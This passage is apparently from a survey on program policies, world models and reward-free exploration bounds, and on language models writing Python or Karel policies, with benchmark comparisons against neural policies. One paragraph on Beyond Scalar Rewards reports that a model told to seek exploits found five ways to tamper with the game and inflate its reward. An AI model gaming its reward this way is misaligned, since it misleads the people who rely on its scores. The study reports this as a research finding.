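The same paper shows that simpler bets are enough. The original bets list every order in which successes and failures can occur, about a quadrillion sequences for 50 attempts. The new bets list only two, such as "the lamp comes on three times in a row" and "the lamp stays off five times in a row". The error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the general bound of Theorem 1, but for imperfect agents the proof again assumes δ is below 1/2.

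All of these results concern new goals, not new dynamics. *General agents contain world models* argues that coping with new dynamics requires strictly more knowledge, because the agent must also know what causes what. Suppose a bell in the room rings exactly when the lamp is on. An agent that knows this can serve any goal involving the two. But if someone removes the bulb, the agent must know whether the lamp triggers the bell or the bell triggers the lamp to predict whether the bell will still ring.

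### The price in data

An agent that must learn its world from experience needs more data if it is to handle different goals. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) studies how much more. The agent first explores without any reward. It then receives a reward function and must find a good policy for it without collecting more data.

Their method builds a world model that any standard planner can use, for any number of reward functions. For each state, the agent learns policies that reach that state as often as possible. It then gathers data with a mixture of these policies and estimates the transition probabilities by counting. The method can neglect states that the agent hardly ever reaches under any policy, since they make little difference to any goal.

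The table lists how many episodes the best current methods need in the worst case, leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors. This depends on the number of states |S|, actions |A| and steps per episode H, and on the accuracy ε. A policy is ε-optimal if its expected total reward per episode is within ε of the best possible. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, so the total is at most H. The laws of the world may differ from one step of an episode to the next.

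| Goals the agent must serve | Leading term | Lower-order term |
|---|---|---|
| One, known in advance | \|S\|\|A\|H³/ε² | None |
| M goals, known in advance | \|S\|\|A\|H³ log M/ε² | None |
| Any goal from a limited class, revealed after exploring | \|S\|\|A\|H³/ε² | \|S\|²\|A\|H⁴/ε |
| Any goal at all, revealed after exploring | \|S\|²\|A\|H³/ε² | None |

The third row comes from *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026). "Limited" means that the number of possible reward functions grows only polynomially with |S|, |A| and H. Ridel and Cohen also proved that no method can improve on the last row by more than logarithmic factors, which confirmed a conjecture from 2024.

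The last row has an extra factor of |S|. To serve one goal, the agent only needs to estimate, for each state and action, the average value of the states the action leads to. The number of attempts this takes doesn't depend on how many next states there are. An agent that must be able to serve any goal has to know the whole distribution over next states. Even if its error in each probability is tiny, a reward function could favour exactly the states whose probabilities it has overestimated, and the errors would then add up.

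Jin and colleagues prove this by constructing a world in which a tree of known paths leads to many junctions. At each junction, every action sends the agent to one of many final states with almost equal probability. The agent has to learn a distribution over roughly |S| outcomes at each of roughly |S| junctions, which gives |S|². Ridel and Cohen let the agent wait at the start of the tree and make the junctions behave differently at each time step, which adds another factor of H.

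In the room, by contrast, each action has only two possible results, which differ in whether the lamp is on. Trying every action once in every state would take 472,500 attempts and would reveal everything except the lamp's odds. The factor of |S| is therefore a worst case and not a typical requirement for having a world model.

### How many goals make it expensive?

Jin and colleagues left open whether serving a shorter list of goals, fixed in advance, would take less data than serving every possible goal. Chen and Zhang (2026) proved in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that it does. Their bound, in the second row of the table, grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals. For 1,000 goals the extra factor is about 7, while training a separate policy for each goal from scratch would multiply the data needed by 1,000.

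Their agent keeps one shared estimate of the transitions. For each goal, it calculates an optimistic value from this estimate and a cautious one from fresh data. A wide gap between the two means that the agent still knows too little to serve that goal, so it practises that goal more often. It ends up with one policy per goal, all based on the same model.

Chen and Zhang also proved a lower bound that contains the smaller of log M and |S|, which connects the second row of the table to the last. The logarithm approaches |S| only if the list of goals is extremely long. In the room, this would happen if every possible set of target states were a separate goal. There are 2^67,500 such sets, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 47,000. The goals that people would give the robot, such as "ball in a corner" or "key next to the door", number in the thousands at most.

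The third and fourth rows are harder to compare because the lower-order term, which comes from first having to find a good way to explore, can dominate. Ridel and Cohen's method saves the full factor of |S| only if ε is below about 1/(|S|H). For a world with as many states as the room and episodes of 20 steps, that is an error of less than one millionth in a total reward that can be as high as 20. At a more realistic ε of 0.01, the bounds differ by a factor of about 5 instead of 67,500, and at ε = 0.05 the advantage is gone. This condition is still much looser than that of the 2024 method, which needed ε below about 1/(|S||A|H)³. Chen and Zhang's bound has no such condition, but their agent has to know the goals while it explores.

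Under these bounds, a policy for one goal is hardly easier to learn than a model that serves a few thousand known goals, because the bounds include details the single-goal agent could ignore. The agent doesn't know at the outset that the lamp is irrelevant, so the bounds count every state. If someone told it, |S| would be half as large.

The theorems about extracting a world model treat the policy as a black box, so they apply equally to a program and a neural network. They show what information a policy for many goals must contain, but not how long the program must be. A program could satisfy them by including a world model and a planner. The data bounds assume that the agent learns each state and action separately, as if filling in a table. The line `n.robot = move(s.robot, action)` covers the robot's movement in all 67,500 states, so an agent that guesses this rule after a few steps needs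 far less data than the bounds suggest, and a programmer who has read a description of the room needs no data at all.

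## How are program policies made, in small task languages and in Python?

A person can write the programs for goals A and B in a few minutes. A good controller for a racing car is much harder to write, because it depends on numbers that nobody knows in advance. Researchers have therefore developed methods that find program policies automatically, at first by searching through programs in domain-specific languages and later by using language models to write Python code.

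### A small language for driving

Verma and colleagues worked with TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and based their language on PID controllers. A PID controller (short for proportional-integral-derivative) is a standard engineering tool that keeps a measured quantity near a target. It adds up three terms, which depend on the current error, the sum of recent errors and how fast the reading is changing. Verma and colleagues expected a program that switches between several such controllers to drive well, but they didn't know which numbers to use or when to switch. They wrote down what they did know as a grammar, which looks like this in simplified notation:

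```
P ::= target - latest reading of a sensor
I ::= sum of (target - reading) over the last five readings
D ::= previous reading - latest reading
C ::= c1*P + c2*I + c3*D                          (a PID controller)
B ::= c0 + c1*sensor1 + ... + ck*sensork > 0  |  B or B  |  B and B
E ::= C  |  if B then E else E                    (a whole program)
```

Each line gives the permitted ways to build one kind of expression, with vertical bars between the alternatives. The search has to choose the sensors, the constants and the number of branches. It found this program for the accelerator, again in simplified form:

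```
target = 0.44 if -0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001 else 0.40
accelerate = 3.97 * (target - RPM)
           + 0.01 * (sum of target - RPM over the last five readings)
           + 48.79 * (previous RPM - RPM)
```

The program aims for a slightly higher engine speed (RPM) when the car is in the middle of the track. If the car is in the middle and the engine speed has been steady at 0.40, the output is about 0.16. If the engine speed has just jumped from 0.39 to 0.40, the last term subtracts about 0.49, so the car eases off.

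### Copying a neural teacher

It is hard to search for such programs by reward alone, because a small change to a constant or a condition can turn a fast lap into a crash. Verma and colleagues' method, neurally directed program search (NDPS), has the program imitate a neural policy instead:

1. Train a neural policy to drive the track with ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Let it drive a lap, and record what it observes and does.
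3. List program shapes that the grammar allows, shortest first, and fit their constants so that they imitate the recorded actions. Race the best imitators and keep the one with the highest reward.
4. Race a lap with the current program. For every moment of that lap, compute what the neural policy would have done, and add the answers to the record.
5. Try programs with a similar structure, and keep the one whose actions are closest to the neural policy's across the whole record.
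6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the reward stops improving.

Step 4 is necessary because an imperfect copy soon gets into situations its teacher never encountered, such as heading for a wall. When Verma and colleagues left this step out, the search found no program within 12 hours that could finish the race on either of two tracks. The same happened when they removed the grammar's restrictions and searched the full language. Without the neural teacher, the search succeeded only on the easier track, and the resulting program took about twice as long per lap. Removing every "if" mattered less, making programs 0.04 seconds per lap slower on the easier track and 6 seconds slower on the harder one.

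A program that copies a teacher can also copy its failures. In *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) ran NDPS 25 times on each of five tracks. On every track, the programs crashed as often as the neural policies they imitated, from 24% of runs on the easiest track to 92% on the hardest. A teacher may also drive in a way that no program in the language can reproduce.

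PROPEL keeps the teacher close to what a program can express. It starts from a simple program and adds a small neural correction to the program's output. Reinforcement learning improves the correction while the program stays fixed. PROPEL then searches for a new program that imitates the old program and the correction together, discards the correction and starts the next round. The paper proves that imitation errors do not build up from round to round if the objective being minimized is a convex function of the policy, which is a strong assumption.

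PROPEL's programs crashed in 4% to 16% of runs. On the three tracks that NDPS usually finished, their median lap times were 6% to 13% shorter than those of NDPS. But a person had supplied PROPEL's starting program, a cautious controller that took 313 seconds to lap one track. PROPEL's final program lapped the same track in 94 seconds. When PROPEL started from a neural policy instead, it failed on several tracks. The method therefore depended on human knowledge for its starting program as well as its language.

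### Searching a learned space of programs

Karel is a small robot in a grid world with walls and markers, which it can pick up and put down. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, used a language for Karel with loops but no constants to tune, apart from the number of repetitions:

```
statement ::= action  |  statement; statement
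            | while condition: statement
            | repeat n times: statement
            | if condition: statement
            | if condition: statement else: statement
condition ::= sensor  |  not sensor
sensor    ::= frontIsClear  |  leftIsClear  |  rightIsClear
            | markersPresent  |  noMarkersPresent
action    ::= move  |  turnLeft  |  turnRight  |  putMarker  |  pickMarker
```

One of their six tasks, TopOff, is to add a marker wherever there already is one. If the markers lie along a row and Karel starts at one end of it, facing the other, this program is enough:

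```
while frontIsClear:
    if markersPresent: putMarker
    move
if markersPresent: putMarker
```

The LEAPS method finds programs from reward alone, without a neural teacher. A program is a string of separate symbols, so there is no obvious way to adjust it slightly, as one could a number. LEAPS therefore learns to represent programs as lists of numbers. It first generates 50,000 random programs from the grammar, without using any task, and trains two networks on 35,000 of them, an encoder that turns each program into a list of numbers and a decoder that turns the list back into a program.

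If the networks learned only to reproduce the text, similar numbers could represent programs that behave very differently. Programs with different text can also behave the same way, such as "move; move" and "repeat 2 times: move". LEAPS therefore also rewards the networks when the decoded program acts like the original, and trains a third network to predict the original program's actions from its numbers. In a test of how well LEAPS could reproduce the behaviour of four given programs, these two additions raised the average score from 0.67 to 0.84, out of a maximum of 1.1.

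For each task, LEAPS then samples many lists of numbers, decodes them into programs, runs the programs and records their rewards. It repeats this, sampling closer to the lists that did best. Scores on the six tasks ranged from a perfect 1.00 for climbing a staircase and solving a maze to 0.18 for collecting the markers along the walls of a house. LEAPS scored 0.45 on Harvester, where Karel only has to pick up a marker from every square. The program for this is longer and more complicated than most of the random programs from which LEAPS learned its space. *Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs* (2023) addresses this limit by chaining several programs from such a space.

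The learned space may not have been necessary. *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (2024) found that making random edits to the program itself and keeping the edits that improved it worked better than searching the learned space.

### Programs that remember what they are doing

The driving program acts only on the last few sensor readings, so it has no record of being halfway through a manoeuvre. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* (Inala, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) adds this kind of memory by using state machines. A state machine is always in one of a few modes, each with its own rule for acting and conditions for switching to another mode.

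In their main example, a car has to leave a parking space between two other cars. The method found this policy:

| Mode | Speed and steering angle | When it switches |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and left | 2.4 and 0.35 | To "back and right" when the car in front is within 0.31; to "forward and right" once the sideways position x is at most −1.13 |
| Back and right | −2.0 and −0.09 | To "forward and left" when the car behind is within 0.33 |
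| Forward and right | 1.6 and −0.35 | Stops when the car's angle is at most 1.58, which is almost exactly parallel to the lane |

The car alternates between the first two modes until it can get out, so the same policy can make two manoeuvres in a large space and many in a small one.

A teacher and a student find the state machine together. For each of several starting positions, the teacher computes a fixed sequence of actions and how long each should last. The student looks for one state machine that could have produced all these sequences. It estimates which mode each action belongs to, averages the actions within each mode and searches for conditions that explain the switches between modes. The teacher then computes new sequences, preferring ones that the student's machine would be likely to produce, and the cycle repeats. No policy in the paper needed more than four modes. Inala and colleagues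 do not expect the method to work for large machines, because the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of modes.

The teacher computes its sequences with a model of how the car moves, so the method needs a world model to find the policy, even though the finished policy doesn't contain one. *Program Machine Policy* (2023) combines state machines with the approach of LEAPS by using a whole readable program as the rule for each mode.

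### Who decides what the program can see?

In all of these methods, a person removed most of the irrelevant detail before the search began. TORCS offers up to 89 sensors, but Verma and colleagues let their search use only 29. A Karel program receives five yes-or-no answers about Karel's immediate surroundings instead of the whole grid. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* that these sensor functions, which determine what the agent can observe, explain part of the success of program policies.

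Suppose we design a language for the room with the sensors `holdingKey`, `atKey` and `atDoorstep` and the actions `stepToKey`, `stepToDoorstep`, `pickup` and `toggle`. A search will find a program for goal A almost at once, because there are so few to try. The language has no sensor for the ball, so its programs don't have to learn to ignore the ball, but they also can't achieve goal B except by luck.

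A designer can avoid this by including sensors and actions for everything that a future goal might involve, but then there are more programs to search. Inala and colleagues say that different problems can use different grammars, which keeps each search small but requires more design work.

Even within one language, a new task requires a new search. NDPS uses a separate neural teacher and produces a separate program for each race track. LEAPS uses the same learned space for all six Karel tasks but searches it again for each one, producing six programs.

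### Writing the goal into the language

A program can serve many goals if its language lets it refer to the goal. Researchers in automated planning have studied this most closely. They usually describe a task in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) as a domain and a problem. The domain defines what each action requires and changes, so it is a world model. The problem lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. Generalised planning is the search for one program that solves a class of problems in the same domain.

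Such a program receives the goal as an input but often hardly needs to read it. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) points out that in Spanner, a standard domain, the usual problem generator produces only problems in which every nut starts loose and must end tight. A program for these problems can therefore have "tighten every nut" written into it.

This does not work for building a given tower, which most planning programs cannot do, according to *On Policy Reuse*, by Bonet, Drexler and Geffner. Five blocks can form 120 different towers of five, and the program has to look up which one to build.

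The paper's language makes this possible with goal predicates and registers. Each relation that can appear in a goal has a goal predicate, which records what must be true at the end. If `on(a, b)` means that block a is on block b now, `on_G(a, b)` means that a must be on b when the program finishes. Comparing the two shows which blocks are out of place. A register is a memory cell that holds an object, so a rule can refer to "the block in register 0" or "the block directly above it" instead of naming a particular block.

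Bonet, Drexler and Geffner then build policies that call one another. The simplest puts any block x on any block y. It uses one register to mark x or y if something is on top of it, and moves a second register up the pile to find the top block. It puts that block on the table, repeats this until x and y are both clear, and then puts x on y. Two further policies use it to build any arrangement of blocks. In Python, they would look roughly like this:

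```python
def blocks(goal):                       # goal: pairs (upper, lower)
    while misplaced(goal):
        tower(goal, lowest_misplaced(goal))

def tower(goal, x):
    below, above = goal_below(x, goal), goal_above(x, goal)
    if below: put_on(x, below)
    else:     put_on_table(x)
    if above: tower(goal, above)        # continue upwards
```

This policy can take on a new goal without being rewritten, and it needs neither a world model nor a planner. Program policies are therefore not inherently limited to one goal. However, this one can pursue only goals that its language can express, which here are arrangements of blocks. A request never to let the red block touch the table would need a different policy. The paper deals only with how to represent such policies, using hand-written examples, and leaves open how an algorithm might learn them.

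Language models can write programs of this kind. *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models* (2023) had a model write one Python program for each domain. In its Delivery domain, the goal lists the locations the agent must serve, and the program must produce a working plan for any such list within 30 seconds. *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025) describes the procedure. The model summarises the domain, chooses a strategy and turns it into Python. An automatic debugger then runs the program on training tasks, and the model revises it based on the results.

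PDDL goals can be quite varied. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) gives an example goal that requires a package to be at the office and a truck to have a capacity of at least 7. But the program only has to work for the kinds of goals in its class of problems, and somebody has to choose that class.

### Asking a language model for the program

Language models are trained on far more Python than Karel code. LLM-GS, a method that Liu and colleagues published in 2025, therefore has a language model write Python programs for a task and then translate them into Karel's language. A search starts from the translated programs, edits them, and keeps the changes that earn more reward. The programs draw on the model's general knowledge about how to solve the task, and the search corrects their mistakes.

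Code as Policies, the robot system by Liang and colleagues, leaves out the search. Its prompt contains example commands with matching Python code, which show the model the available functions for perception and movement. The model then writes code for a new command. In the room, the command "put the ball in a corner" might produce this:

```python
walk_to(position("ball"))
pick_up()
walk_to(nearest_corner())
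drop()
```

If `nearest_corner` does not exist yet, the system asks the model to write that function too. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) explains that once the program is running, its code determines what happens next, without further input from the model. The program above fails if the robot is already holding the key, even though the code looks reasonable.

How often such programs work depends heavily on the instruction, even for the same task. *RoboInspector* (2025) tested eight language models with Code as Policies on three robot tasks, each with two versions of the instruction. Averaged over the models, success rates ranged from 65% to 85%. For the task of rotating an object, changing the instruction raised GPT-4's success rate from 64% to 92%. Newer models are more capable than those tested.

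Voyager, which Wang and colleagues released in 2023, is an agent for Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build tools from them. A language model writes a program for a task and revises it using any errors and feedback from the game. Once the model, in a separate call, judges that the task is complete, Voyager stores the program in a skill library with a description of what it does. For a later task, Voyager looks up the skills with the most relevant descriptions, and the new program can call them, much as the block-stacking policies call one another. For example, a program for making an iron pickaxe could call an earlier one for smelting iron. The model still has to write a new program to combine the stored skills.

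### Writing, testing and rewriting

The model's first program is often poor, so newer systems let the model revise it after seeing how it performs. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) used this approach for two games in which ten agents share a world. In Gathering, the agents collect apples and can temporarily knock each other out. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a polluted river.

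The language model writes a Python policy that all ten agents will use. The policy can read the full state of the game and call helper functions, such as one that finds the shortest path. An automatic check blocks dangerous operations such as file access, and a trial run of 50 steps catches crashes. If the policy fails, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to three times. The agents then play full games of 1,000 steps from several random starts, and the model uses its own code and the results to write an improved version. This cycle of play and revision happens three times.

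The revisions raised rewards substantially in Cleanup. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first drafts earned the whole group an average of −1.01 apples' worth of reward per step, so the agents would have done better by standing still. After three revisions, the average was 1.14. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average rose from 0.45 to 1.79.

Gallego also tried giving the models more detailed results, including how equally the agents had shared the rewards. This raised the final averages to 1.37 and 2.75. The detail helped because the group can earn the same low reward with too few cleaners or too many, and the reward alone does not show which. With too few, the apples run out early, and with too many, the cleaners earn much less than the others. Models given these figures wrote policies that adjusted the number of cleaners to the amount of pollution.

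*Beyond Scalar Rewards* also shows a disadvantage of general-purpose languages. A Karel program can only move, turn and handle markers, but a Python program can do anything its execution environment permits. When Gallego instructed a model to look for exploits, it found five ways to tamper with the game itself, some of which increased the reward up to 59 times. He saw no such tampering in the ordinary runs. Still, a high score is weaker evidence of good play for a Python policy than for a Karel policy.

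For continuous control, *Code to Control* has the model write only the structure of the program and leaves the constants to a separate search.

### How well coding agents control robots

Several benchmarks from 2026 measure how reliably current models write programs for robots. *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (October 2026) gave five models the same tools for seeing and moving. Its instructions identify the target object by its location. The table shows how often each model's programs completed the task and how often they acted on the wrong object.

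| Model | Completed the task | Chose a wrong object |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 51.4% | 23.5% |
| GPT-6 | 47.3% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5.1% | 7.2% |

The two small Qwen models chose fewer wrong objects mainly because 83% to 87% of their attempts ended without a decision. For the three large models, roughly half of the failures came from choosing a wrong object. In those cases the robot pursued a different goal from the one in the instruction. A world model would not prevent this kind of error, because someone or something must still translate the instruction into a reward function for the planner.

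*CodeActionBench* (2026) let coding agents revise their programs after seeing camera images and the results of earlier attempts. Across nine combinations of model and agent software, success on 25 simulated tasks ranged from 2.7% to 73.3%. Each task used one fixed scene, so the results do not show whether a successful program would still work if the objects were elsewhere.

*CaP-X* (2026) tested 12 models with different sets of functions, ranging from convenient ones designed by people to basic commands. The models succeeded less often as the researchers removed the human-designed functions. Python can express any computation, but a Python policy can sense and act only through the functions it receives. A library of robot functions therefore plays a similar role to a domain-specific language, and its designer decides much of what the policy can see and do.

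### Which part of the system takes on the new goal?

Code as Policies can take on both goal A and goal B, but only by writing a new program for each. What carries over to a new goal therefore lies outside the program, unless the program can read the goal, as the block-stacking policies do:

| Method | What carries over to a new task | What the new task requires |
|---|---|---|
| NDPS and PROPEL | The language | A search for a program, guided by newly trained networks |
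| LEAPS | The language and the learned space of programs | A new search of that space |
| Block-stacking policies with goal predicates | The whole program | Only a description of the new arrangement |
| Code as Policies | The language model and the robot functions | A new program |
| Voyager | The language model, the game functions and all stored skills | A new program, which can call old ones |
| Gallego's method | The language model and the helper functions | A new program and several rounds of play |

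Writing programs for both goals in the room requires knowing that a key opens a door and that a robot with a full hand cannot pick up a ball. The model gets this knowledge from its training or its prompt, while a function such as `walk_to` contains the knowledge of how to get around. Together, the model and its functions turn a goal and observations into actions, so they form a goal-conditioned policy. If they performed well enough on a wide enough range of long goals in a fixed world, the theorems on extracting world models would apply to them, even though no single program the model wrote would contain a world model.

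Language models have made it much easier to produce a program for a new goal. NDPS first has to train a neural policy for the track, and Verma and colleagues allowed up to 12 hours for the search that follows. A language model can write a first draft in a single call, and the program then runs without the model. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* proposes a middle course for robots, in which the model writes reusable tools and chooses which one to run next, so it makes one decision per complete motion instead of one per small step.

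Testing takes less effort than before, but the effort has not fallen as much. The success rates above are too low to trust a new program untested, and testing the program for goal A reveals little about the program for goal B. Only the tests of shared parts, such as `walk_to` or a stored skill, remain useful. More of the testing carries over with a world model. If tests have shown that the model correctly predicts what happens when the robot picks up the ball, that prediction holds for every goal, and a new goal adds only a reward function to check. The planner may still encounter untested situations, because a new goal can lead the robot to parts of the world that earlier goals did not require it to visit.

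## How do program policies compare with neural policies?

Verma et al., Inala et al. and Trivedi et al. each reported that program policies handle new situations better than neural ones. Their programs drove on unseen race tracks, got out of tighter parking spaces and worked on much larger Karel grids, while most of the networks they tested failed. In 2025, Rajabpour et al. repeated these comparisons with small changes to the networks' training, and much of the difference disappeared.

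### Racing on unseen tracks

In the original TORCS experiments, the networks lapped their training tracks faster than the programs did, but crashed on every new track. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the networks had simply learned to drive too fast. At each moment, the networks received this reward:

β·V·cos θ − |V·sin θ| − V·|d|

V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the car's distance from the centre line. For a car pointing straight along the track, the reward is V × (β − |d|), so driving faster increases the reward only while |d| is below β. Rajabpour and colleagues lowered β from 1, its value in the original experiments, to 0.5. This halves the distance from the centre line within which speed increases the reward, and so favours more cautious driving.

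| Track | Program (NDPS) | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 | 76% of the 13 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 | 69% of the 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 | All 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 | All 4 |

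A neural driver can therefore cope with a new track if its training does not push it to drive as fast as possible on the old one. Rajabpour and colleagues also conjecture that if the search had found faster programs, those programs would have crashed on new tracks.

Speed does not fully explain which policies can finish new tracks, though. On G-Track-1, the programs lapped 16 seconds faster than the cautious networks. They still finished both new tracks in all three runs, while about a quarter of the cautious networks failed on each. But the cautious networks trained on Aalborg were faster than the programs on all three of their tracks.

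The samples are also small. Even if only half of all successful Aalborg networks could handle a new track, all four in a sample of four would do so about 6% of the time. The program results come from three runs per training track, and NDPS often crashed in the larger test by Verma, Le and colleagues. Most of the cautious networks never learned to finish a lap of their training track.

### Larger grids and tighter parking spaces

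In Karel, a policy's inputs mattered more than whether it was a program. LEAPS programs sense only the robot's immediate surroundings. Trivedi and colleagues compared them with a network that received the whole grid and with a recurrent network, which has a memory, that received the same local view as the programs. Rajabpour and colleagues later gave a small network without a memory the local sensor readings and its own last action.

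That input matters because a robot halfway along a staircase can get the same sensor readings going up as going down, and knowing its last move is enough to tell the two apart. All the policies trained on 8-by-8 or 12-by-12 grids. The table shows their scores on 100-by-100 grids (1.00 is perfect).

| Policy | Staircase | Maze | TopOff | Four corners | Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAPS program | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
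| Network that sees the whole grid | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Recurrent network, local view | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Small network, local sensors and last action | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

A network that sees the whole grid can pick up accidental patterns that hold only on small grids. A network with local sensors can instead learn a rule such as "follow the right wall", which works on grids of any size. Rajabpour and colleagues also trained their network on every possible placement of the robot and its goal where this was practical, so variety in training may have helped too.

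LEAPS scored low on TopOff because its search didn't find a solution, not because programs can't express one. A few lines of Karel code can solve the task.

Parking remained hard for both kinds of policy. The two parked cars were 12.0 to 13.5 units apart in training and 11.0 to 12.0 in the test. The state machines of Inala and colleagues succeeded in 26% of training cases and 16% of test cases, while neural policies succeeded in 86% of training cases and 18% of test cases. However, 2 of the 30 state machines solved all 100 test cases, and none of the 15 networks did. Someone who could test many candidates and keep the best would prefer the state machines, but a randomly chosen policy of either kind would probably fail in the test.

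### A maze that favours programs

Rajabpour and colleagues argue that better tests would require things that are hard for networks to learn, such as keeping a queue of places to explore. For example, they built SparseMaze, whose corridors are two squares wide, so that following a wall no longer reliably leads to the goal. They trained a recurrent network on 20-by-20 mazes, and it scored 0.09 on mazes of that size and 0.11 on 100-by-100 mazes. To produce a program, they used FunSearch, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite code and keeps the versions that score best. After 21 rounds it had produced breadth-first search, which scored 1.00 on both sizes.

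In this comparison, the two policies had different inputs, which is the same flaw that Rajabpour and colleagues found in the older ones. The program takes the position of every wall and of the goal as input, while the network was meant to work from the squares around it. The result also comes from a single run of FunSearch. Breadth-first search is a planner, so the experiment shows that a language model can write a planner when it has a map. That is useful, but we can learn little from it about programs that only react.

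Networks can also handle larger problems than they were trained on if their structure suits the task. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) trained neural policies on small planning problems and tested them on larger ones, in one domain going from at most 6 spanners in training to as many as 24 in testing. The remaining failures came more from limits on what the networks could represent than from the learning method. For example, a network that passes information between neighbouring objects a fixed number of times cannot compute paths with more steps than that.

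### Programs that choose their own features

In the older experiments, people chose the sensors, but coding agents can now work out what a program needs to measure. In *Pixel Code Policy*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent 50 demonstrations of each robot task, including camera images, and had it write a policy that uses no neural network when it runs. The agent looks for the few measurements that a motion requires. To insert a pin, for instance, the program finds the hole by matching a small image of it and calculates the pin's direction, without describing the rest of the scene.

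On 15 tasks with real robots, the programs succeeded in 84.7% of trials, against 41.7% for π0.5, a large pretrained robot network that Jiang and colleagues trained further for each task. Both could use all the cameras and started from the same object positions, 20 per task. The programs' lead was larger on tasks that required precision (81% against 24%) or memory (91% against 34%). For each task, the researchers generated three programs and picked one using validation trials, which gave the programs some advantage.

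The gap was smaller on RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated tasks, where the programs averaged 78.2% and π0.5 averaged 70.7%. But this compares 50 separate programs with one network trained on all 50 tasks together. The programs did better on 28 tasks, tied on 4 and did worse on 18.

Some of the programs also handled situations well outside the demonstrations. One follows a ball hidden under a cup while a person shuffles the cups. The demonstrations included at most three swaps, but the program could follow much longer sequences because it updates the position of the ball's cup after every swap. Changes in appearance were harder to handle. The program for folding a dark-blue towel recognised the towel by its colour, so the agent had to rewrite that part after one demonstration with a light-blue towel. The new version separated the towel from the background, and it also worked on a green towel,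 which appeared in none of the demonstrations.

*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* found a similar weakness in four MiniGrid tasks. Its programs solved every test when they were given a view of 7 by 7 squares, but only 0% to 11% when the view was 5 by 5 squares or the whole grid. Even the extra information in the whole grid did not help, because the code was written for a different input format. One revision, made without any new experience, restored the success rate to between 99% and 100%. In a StarCraft battle, by contrast, reducing the units' sight range cut the programs' win rate from 85% to 4%, and a revision did not help. Networks trained with the shorter range won 95% of their battles.

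The same paper compares programs with neural policies on the tasks they were built for. The programs beat standard reinforcement learning in 15 of 16 games and simulated control tasks, but did worse when both had to learn precise continuous control from recordings. On simulated walking and running, the programs scored 59.9 on average, against 80.6 for the best neural method. On controlling a robot hand, they scored 17.4 against 34.8. The coding agent could read the simulator's source code, which the neural methods could not use, but its programs still solved all the MiniGrid tests when it had no access to that code.

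A network can also perform poorly because of how researchers trained it. In *COvolve* (2026), a language model writes both policies and increasingly difficult environments. Standard neural methods scored close to zero in the harder MiniGrid environments, but the language model also failed consistently when it had to write a policy for the hardest environment without practising on easier ones.

### Giving a network the goal

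None of these experiments tests a finished policy on a new goal. The usual way to prepare a network for new goals is goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. The network learns Q(s, a, g), the value of action a in state s for goal g, instead of the action value Q(s, a). Researchers call such a network a universal value function approximator.

Its experience can serve several goals because the goal affects only the reward, not what happens in the room. Suppose the robot has the goal of putting the ball on the middle square, but drops it two squares to the left. For the original goal this is a failure. The learning algorithm can relabel the same sequence of moves as if the goal had been the square where the ball ended up, and then it is a success. This is hindsight relabelling. For each step from state s to state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate of Q(s, a, g) towards

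R(s′, g) + γ · max Q(s′, a′, g)

where the maximum is over the next action a′, and g can be any goal whose reward the algorithm can calculate.

In principle, every step could teach the network something about every goal, but relabelling each step hundreds of times is slow. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, avoid this with a network called LEO. It outputs the values of all actions for all goals at once, without taking a goal as input, so one update covers every goal. They tested it in Craftax, a game of gathering, crafting and fighting, with 512 goals such as "collect one wood", "make a stone pickaxe" and "stand next to a zombie". LEO learned 34% more slowly than a network that updates for one goal at a time, but 264 times faster than one that relabels every step for every goal.

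LEO did better than the usual methods on hard goals but often worse on easy ones. It has to divide its capacity among 512 goals, while a network that receives the goal as input can use its capacity for that goal. The best results came from training both kinds of network together, so that LEO could guide the other network towards goals it had not yet reached.

Even so, the combined method failed at many goals. After a billion steps, one version could collect one wood almost every time, make a stone pickaxe 87% of the time and collect one piece of coal 57% of the time, but it never made an iron pickaxe. Its success at stocking wood fell sharply as the target rose, from 90% of attempts for 10 to 14 wood to 7% for 15 to 19 and none for 20 to 24. A program with the line `while wood < n: chop()` would apply the same rule to any n, although the player would still have to stay alive and find enough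 trees.

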